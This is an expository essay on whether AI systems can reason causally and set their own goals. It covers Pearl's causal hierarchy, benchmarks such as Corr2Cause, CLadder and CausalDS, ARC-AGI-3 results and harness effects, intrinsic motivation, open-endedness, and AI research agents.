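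Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, as opposed to seeing that X happens to equal x.

Suppose two switches, A and B, always agree, and each is on half the time. An observer who records their positions a million times will find both on in about half the records and both off in the rest. At least three arrangements would produce those records:

| What drives the switches | Chance that B is on if someone turns A on | Chance that A is on if someone turns B on |
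|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 100% | 50% |
| B drives A | 50% | 100% |
| A hidden timer drives both | 50% | 50% |

A bigger computer could process a trillion records, but it would only estimate the one half more precisely. Ten experiments are far more useful. If someone turns A on at ten random times and B is on every time, A almost certainly drives B, because without A's influence this would happen only once in 1,024 attempts.

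Experiments can still leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose that half the treated patients and half the untreated patients in a drug trial survive. The results would be the same whether the drug did nothing or saved half the patients and killed the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second.

### A harmful drug that looks helpful

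Bareinboim and colleagues also give an invented example in which observation leads to the wrong conclusion. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors usually prescribe it for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival when doctors choose who gets it | 74% | 32% |
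| Survival if everyone or no one gets it | 25% | 40% |

The drug seems to more than double the survival rate because 74% of the patients who took it were resistant, compared with 25% of all patients. Counterfactual reasoning shows that the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died and would have killed about 90% of the untreated patients who survived.

A researcher who knows how the doctors chose can get the right answer without an experiment. Among patients with the same blood pressure, resistance doesn't affect who gets the drug, so the treated and untreated patients are comparable. The researcher calculates survival separately for each blood-pressure group and weights the results by the size of the group:

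P(survival | do(drug)) = Σ P(survival | drug, z) × P(z),

where z is whether a patient has high blood pressure. About 24% of patients have it, and all of those who took the drug survived. Among the other 76%, only 1.6% of those who took it survived. The formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, which matches the effect of giving the drug to everyone.

This depends on knowing what influences what. If the doctors had also recognised resistance in some way that the records left out, the same formula would give a wrong answer, and the records would not show the mistake. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note more generally that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those required to describe associations.

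### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that this kind of ambiguity is normal. For almost any system, even complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system picked at random has zero chance of being an exception.

The exceptions concern only the step from interventions to counterfactuals. For example, if experiments show that switch B always copies switch A, there is only one possible answer to what B would have done had A been on. The gap between association and intervention has no exceptions. For any set of linked variables, a mathematician can construct a rival model in which a single hidden cause produces the same observations but interventions have different effects.

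This limit is separate from the usual limits on computation. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a system that can represent only facts from a lower level cannot reach a higher one, however much time, memory or data it has.

They also warn that the theorem doesn't prove causal inference impossible. It rules out conclusions about interventions from observations alone, without further assumptions. A researcher can still use knowledge of how doctors prescribe, and an agent can still turn a switch. They place reinforcement learning at the intervention level because the agent acts and sees what follows.

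Language models are harder to classify. In pretraining they only read text, but some of that text describes experiments. A model that reads that a drug cut survival from 40% to 25% in a randomised trial has learned the result of an intervention without running the trial. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only associations, but it is disputed whether language models are such systems.

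### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, using a benchmark called Corr2Cause. It has 207,972 questions about systems of two to six variables with no hidden causes. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal relation. The model has to decide whether that relation must be true.

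For example, suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. If C caused both A and B, or if A affected B through C, then A and B would correlate. So A and B must both cause C, and "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is known. A could cause C and C cause B, B could cause C and C cause A, or C could cause both. "A directly causes C" is true in only one of these cases, so it is invalid.

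Fewer than one in five of the proposed relations are valid, so a program that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of "valid" answers that are correct and recall is the share of valid relations that the model finds. GPT-4 had a precision of 21% and a recall of 48%, for an F1 of 29 out of 100. Random guessing scored 20, and the best of the 17 models scored 33.

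Fine-tuning on the benchmark seemed to solve the problem until the researchers reworded the proposed relations or renamed the variables, replacing A, B and C with Z, Y and X. These are F1 scores for three of the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Original questions | Reworded | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 95 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94 | 56 | 32 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 86 | 65 | 47 |

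The models had evidently learned the style of the questions along with whatever they learned about causes. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) concludes from these early results that larger models and generic training are not enough. That conclusion is too broad, because none of the 17 models was a modern reasoning model.

A better procedure helped even without retraining. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led models through the PC algorithm, a standard method for this task, one question at a time. The algorithm begins with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once other variables are known. It then works out which way the remaining links can point. This improved the results of five models, and the gains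 remained after renaming and rewording. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) applied a similar step-by-step approach to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Such methods require the model to write out more steps, so faster inference makes them more practical.

### High scores on CLadder

CLadder, a related benchmark from 2023, has yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), CLadder's software starts from a causal graph, calculates the right answer and uses templates to turn the problem into a short story. Each question supplies the graph and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the benchmark therefore tests whether a model can carry out a formal calculation when it has everything it needs.

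Early models did only slightly better than chance, while current reasoning models regularly score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. They generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on superficial features of the text. It answered 87% correctly. Many of the questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some action and ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely, so comparing the two numbers is usually enough to answer them.

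Four openly available models that had probably seen little or no CLadder data scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. The benchmark has been public since 2023, so newer commercial models may well have learned its patterns too.

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a proper calculation needs. Without the causal graph and background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model could often guess the graph from the story or from which probabilities the question includes, which weakens this evidence. Models also scored 11 to 21 points above chance when some or all of the numbers were missing. This is harder to explain, though everyday knowledge might help with some stories. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut GPT-5.2's accuracy over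 repeated attempts from 100% to about zero.

On CounterBench, a newer test of counterfactual reasoning, leading models scored 49% to 52%, where chance is 50%. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%. Superficial features therefore seem to predict CounterBench answers too, so it isn't a clean measure of reasoning either.

These problems also make it hard to judge attempts to train models in causal reasoning. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-weight model trained on causal problems with the reinforcement learning method GRPO did well on several other causal benchmarks. CLadder was one of them, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts.

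### Agents that analyse data

A more realistic test is to give an agent a situation and a table of data, then ask for an effect that the data may not reveal. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) does this with newly generated stories. In one, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The agent has to work out which variables it can use to estimate the effect of irrigation on erosion, or decide that the effect can't be determined.

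All twelve models correctly identified the causal structure in the stories. Their most common reasoning error was claiming to determine an effect when the structure didn't allow it. This usually involved an instrument, a variable like the subsidy that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Instruments generally determine the average effect only with further assumptions. Even models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

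GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks in a realistic exam and 90% in a harder one. The 96% is imprecise because the realistic exam had only 34 such tasks. Astra was less good at judging its own uncertainty. It placed fourth overall on the harder exam because the ranges it gave for its estimates were weak. Across all models, three quarters of the ranges that missed the true value were centred in the right place but too narrow.

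Using more computation during the test didn't reliably improve results. Astra used about 5,000 tokens per task on the realistic exam, while GLM 5.3, which came second overall, used about 236,000 and passed 73% of the right-or-wrong tasks. Leban and colleagues also ran three models ten times on a smaller set of tasks. The best of several attempts by the two weaker models came close to Astra's results, but their worst attempts were much less reliable. A fast inference chip can run ten attempts quickly, but an agent without the answers still needs a way to choose the right one.

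### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević and colleagues argue that language models generate text about causes without reasoning causally. Jin and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that the models recite causal knowledge from their training data. A model may reproduce the fact that smoking causes cancer because people have written it many times, but be unable to work out the causes in an unfamiliar system.

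Some evidence supports this. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four older models did worse on causal questions when the source texts were more recent. Recitation would produce this pattern, although the newer questions may also have been harder. The CLadder shortcuts also suggest recitation.

However, passive training can teach a model not only facts but also how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert who first experimented on a system and then used the results. The agents took no actions of their own during training, but when later allowed to act, they could experiment on new systems and find causal links that had never appeared in the training data. This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agents learn the new links by acting. Language models could also learn such a strategy from a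 few worked examples with explanations.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

An agent betting on the position of switch B can do well by assuming that B matches switch A, as long as nobody interferes. If a hidden timer controls both switches and someone starts setting A by hand, that agent will lose half its bets. To keep winning whichever switch people set by hand, it has to act as though it knows what controls what, so its bets reveal a causal model.

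The proof doesn't show that any current language model is robust in this sense, or how an agent would get the data it needs. GPT-5.2's dependence on the word "hard" suggests it wasn't robust on that benchmark. The parrot argument therefore seems right about some answers models give, but it doesn't describe a general limit on what they can learn from text.

### Missing data, methods and compute

When the available observations fit several causes, deciding between them requires an intervention or a justified assumption. Processing the same records faster on any chip provides neither.

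The errors in CausalDS are mostly problems of method. The stories contain the causal structure, and Leban and colleagues note that mathematicians have a complete procedure for deciding whether observations can determine the effect of an intervention. An agent could run that procedure as ordinary software on such small problems, but it would still need to recognise when to use the procedure and accept "unknown" as an answer. Larger training runs may have improved this judgement in recent models, but the benchmark scores don't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better training methods.

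Compute helps most when an agent can carry out the intervention inside a computer. For example, an AI researcher who trains a model with and without one change is running a controlled experiment, and faster training chips let such researchers answer more causal questions. Bareinboim and colleagues say that people can also simulate interventions where they know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology. But a simulation contains only the mechanisms its programmers put in. If they wrongly assumed that A causes B, a faster chip would only produce more runs with the same error.

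In other cases, waiting for real-world results limits the speed of research, much as slow tools limit the speed of reinforcement learning. Suppose researchers want to test the drug from the earlier example by measuring five-year survival. By a standard formula, about 150 patients in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference between survival rates of 25% and 40%. They could treat all 300 patients at the same time, but they would still have to wait five years. If planning and analysis took another six months, doing both instantly would make the project only 1.1 times faster.

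Better causal reasoning could save more time than faster calculation by showing which trials are unnecessary. For example, if hospital records already include patients' blood pressure, researchers could estimate a drug's effect in an afternoon instead of running a trial, provided they are right about how doctors chose whom to treat.

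## Finding and choosing goals, tested by ARC-AGI-3

Good causal reasoning can show that a drug trial is unnecessary, but someone must first decide that the drug is worth studying. A common objection is that current AI lacks autonomous goals and that faster chips won't provide them. The term "autonomous goals" covers three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

| Ability | Example of an AI assistant in a hospital | What a test needs |
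|---|---|---|
| Inferring a goal nobody has stated | It works out from old rotas that nobody should work two nights in a row | A hidden goal that the tester knows |
| Setting subgoals | Asked to shorten waiting times, it decides to deal with the slowest department first | A given goal and a measure of progress |
| Originating ends | It notices that some patients keep coming back and proposes a study of why | Someone to judge whether the new goal was worth pursuing |

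### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions, in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

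Suppose a player presses a key, an intervention in Pearl's sense, and finds that it rotates a shape in one corner. A similar shape next to a door suggests that the goal is to make the two shapes match and then go through the door. The player can then plan the moves.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random moves should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on some first levels.

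Twenty-five of the games are public and 110 are private, split into two sets of 55. The official scores for leading models come from one of the private sets, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the exact games in the test.

### How the score compares AI systems with people

An AI system's score on each level it completes is

min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by the middle-ranked person among those who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%.

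Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those levels, it scores 10%. The overall score is the average across games.

Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything. However, only actions in the game count towards the score, so a system can use any amount of computing to choose its next move. The games are also turn-based, so a slow chip doesn't lower the score.

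Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a system can do better than most people with a score well below 100%.

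### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

The best scores rose very quickly.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March score is the foundation's revised figure from April. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window allowed only one reasoning setting on these games. The model might therefore have done better with more time to think.

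The two September scores are for the same model run in different harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction.

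OpenAI had demonstrated the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds at most 42 grids of 64 by 64 cells, and a long game can take hundreds of moves. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

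ARC Prize then tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Costs are for a whole run, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
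| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Better memory raised Astra's score far more than extra reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Maximum effort cost the least with either harness, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves.

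The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% happened without a faster chip. Across the combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. A chip 3.66 times as fast could make up the lost time in the Standard harness, but the model would still lose its earlier reasoning. Hardware matters indirectly, because the key-value cache for a long conversation takes up memory on the chip.

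Cheaper inference would mainly reduce the cost of playing the games. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $17.78 for a game they attempted and solved. If the AI system's cost fell fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would become as cheap as a person in a little over two years.

### Which score to believe

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same simple interface. In reply to OpenAI's July results, it said that a common setup with no company-specific settings makes the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Some early reports of Astra's success mixed setups, comparing its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the official harness, when the like-for-like figure is 62.7%.

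The adapter seems to make the comparison between Astra and people fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

A harness can also contain a person's solution to the puzzle, which would make a high score meaningless. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter, by contrast, only helps the model remember and contains no strategy for the games.

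Training on similar games is harder to detect. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this probably happened with the foundation's two earlier tests, which used fixed puzzles on coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the code to it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which should make such training less useful, but it could still account for some of the improvement since March.

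Other companies have since caught up. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness each model used, but its score for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the foundation's oldest test but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so doing well on fixed puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games.

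### What winning the games requires

The best models can infer an unstated goal, at least in small games with exact rules. They can also set subgoals. In one game, Astra wrote down a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, pull another back to length 2 and then shorten the first to length 1. It also recorded where the controls were and which parts of a plan it hadn't finished.

A low score is less informative, because a model could have misread the grid, missed a rule, misunderstood the aim or planned badly. *DiG-bench* (2026) can help separate some of these causes. It compares how far models get in games when they are given the rules and when they are not, and rebuilds five of the public ARC games as short texts to reduce the need for spatial reasoning. If a model does well only when given the rules, it probably struggled to discover them.

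The games test whether a model can discover what counts as winning, not whether it can choose its own goals. The designers decided what counts as winning in each game, and the foundation's standard prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." A system could score 100% even if it would have no reason to play without that prompt.

The foundation's paper defines goal-setting more broadly than this, as identifying interesting or desirable states of the world, and mentions the agent's "intrinsic drive". In September, ARC Prize described it more narrowly, as identifying target states with few rewards for guidance. It also acknowledged that the games' goals are closed-ended and that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

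### Agents that set their own goals

Researchers have tried to build a drive of this kind for many years. Intrinsic motivation means that an agent gets its reward from learning or exploring and not from completing a task someone set. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what will happen next and earns a reward when it is wrong:

reward = (what happened − what the agent predicted)².

Rewarding an agent when it fails to predict what it sees next encourages it to visit places it doesn't yet understand. This method has a well-known flaw called the noisy television problem. An agent in front of a screen of random static can never predict the next image, so it keeps earning rewards and never leaves.

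Cédric Colas and colleagues reviewed a more ambitious approach in their 2022 survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. An autotelic agent generates its own goals, chooses among them and learns to achieve them. It needs a representation of each goal, such as "the red block is on the blue one", and a way to check whether it has succeeded.

Such an agent also has to decide which goals to practise. One common method is to measure learning progress:

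progress = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|.

Suppose a robot's success rate has risen from 98% to 99% at picking up a block and from 20% to 45% at stacking two blocks, but has stayed at zero for lifting the table. Its progress, measured as the size of each change, is 0.01, 0.25 and 0. If the robot divides its practice time in proportion to progress, it spends about 96% on stacking and none on the table, which is impossible for it to lift. Random static no longer attracts the robot either, because it makes no progress at predicting static. The measure counts declines as well as gains, so the robot also returns to a skill it is starting to forget.

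Faster computing helps if the agent can practise in a simulator. With 1,000 possible goals, 20 attempts at each and two minutes per attempt, one round of measurements takes about 28 days. A simulator that ran ten times faster would cut this to less than three days. A real robot wouldn't get the same speedup from a chip that was ten times faster, because its body couldn't move ten times faster.

Language models can suggest goals that people are likely to find sensible. In *Voyager*, a 2023 experiment by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 chose each task for an agent in the game Minecraft based on what the agent had and could already do. The agent found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choices with random ones, the number of items fell by 93%. GPT-4 was good at choosing subgoals, but the researchers had given it the overall goal of discovering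 as many different things as possible.

*MAGELLAN*, a method Loris Gaven and colleagues published in 2025, teaches a language-model agent to predict its own learning progress. The agent can use its experience with similar goals to estimate progress on a goal it has never tried, which saves many attempts. It still chose from goals that the researchers had provided.

All these systems follow a rule that a person wrote, but that doesn't seem to rule out their having goals of their own. People got their curiosity from evolution and upbringing, and nobody chooses all their own motives. A more useful test is whether a system can come up with goals that its designers hadn't thought of and that other people later consider worthwhile. Pursuing learning progress doesn't guarantee such goals, because a robot could keep getting better at stacking blocks in ever more elaborate ways that nobody needs.

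### The argument from open-endedness

In a 2024 paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a system open-ended if it keeps producing output that an observer finds both novel and learnable. They argue that a system far beyond human ability must be open-ended to human observers.

The definition depends on ℓ(t, T), the observer's average error when it has seen everything up to time t and predicts the item the system will produce at a later time T.

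- The output is novel if, for any fixed t, items further in the future keep getting harder to predict.
- It is learnable if, for any fixed T, the error falls as t increases, so seeing more of the history helps.

A new mathematical field can meet both conditions. Someone who stopped reading in 1950 would find each later decade's work harder to follow, but reading the work of the 1980s would help them understand a paper from 1990. Random numbers fail because earlier ones don't help predict later ones, and a fixed textbook fails because it eventually has nothing new for the reader.

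Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within Go, because it kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn. Ordinary language models are much broader, but they learn from a fixed collection of data, so an observer could in principle run out of new things to learn from them. The paper therefore suggests combining language models with methods that keep generating new problems.

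More computing power could let such a system run longer and explore more possibilities, but would not keep it from running out of new things. The Go program had an unusual advantage because the rules of the game decide who has won, whereas outside games someone has to decide which new things matter.

The definition leaves much of that decision to the observer. A program that invented an endless series of chess variants, each understandable to someone who knew the earlier ones, could satisfy it without producing a game anyone wanted to play. Open-endedness may be necessary for coming up with good goals, but it doesn't show that the goals are good.

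### Research as a practical test

Research is a better test than games because researchers have to choose questions without knowing whether those questions have answers. They also have to recognise when an unexpected result is interesting and when to abandon an idea. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the organisers had already made the most important choice by fixing the target loss.

AI systems have already solved difficult problems that people posed. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of a result on the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum computers. Both show great ability to pursue a given goal. But mathematicians had already decided that these questions mattered, and that judgment is part of what makes a conjecture valuable.

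Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the research process in two case studies, published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 open questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

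This suggests that engineering was no longer the main obstacle and that the agents lacked research judgement. If so, faster chips would have let the agents finish their code sooner without making the result much more useful. The agents might also have tried more approaches, but someone would still have had to recognise the best one. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is, and both used models older than Astra. The original authors also had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, which may have influenced their verdicts.

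Expert reviewers in one study rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. A 2025 follow-up by Chenglei Si and colleagues, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When reviewers saw the finished projects, their ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared.

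How original an idea sounds may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is worth pursuing. But the experiment used a 2024 model, and the researchers specified the general topics, so it doesn't show what current models could do with complete freedom.

People still choose the goals at the companies with the most capable agents. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

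That statement describes how OpenAI works, but doesn't prove that its models couldn't set research priorities. People may prefer to keep this role even if the models chose better than researchers did. Research priorities determine how a company spends billions of dollars, and its managers are responsible for the consequences. They may also consider it unsafe to let AI systems decide which abilities to develop next, or they may enjoy choosing the questions themselves.

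This reply rebuts one argument that AI agents cannot find and choose goals, but it provides no evidence that they can. A fairer test would ask researchers and AI agents to propose projects separately, with no assigned topic and the same budget for each project. A laboratory could then choose some proposals from each group at random and have mixed teams carry them out without knowing where the ideas came from. Independent experts, also unaware of the source, would judge the results.

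Faster chips could shorten many of the projects, especially those that run entirely on computers. Judging them would take much longer, because other researchers may need years to find out whether a new question leads to useful results.
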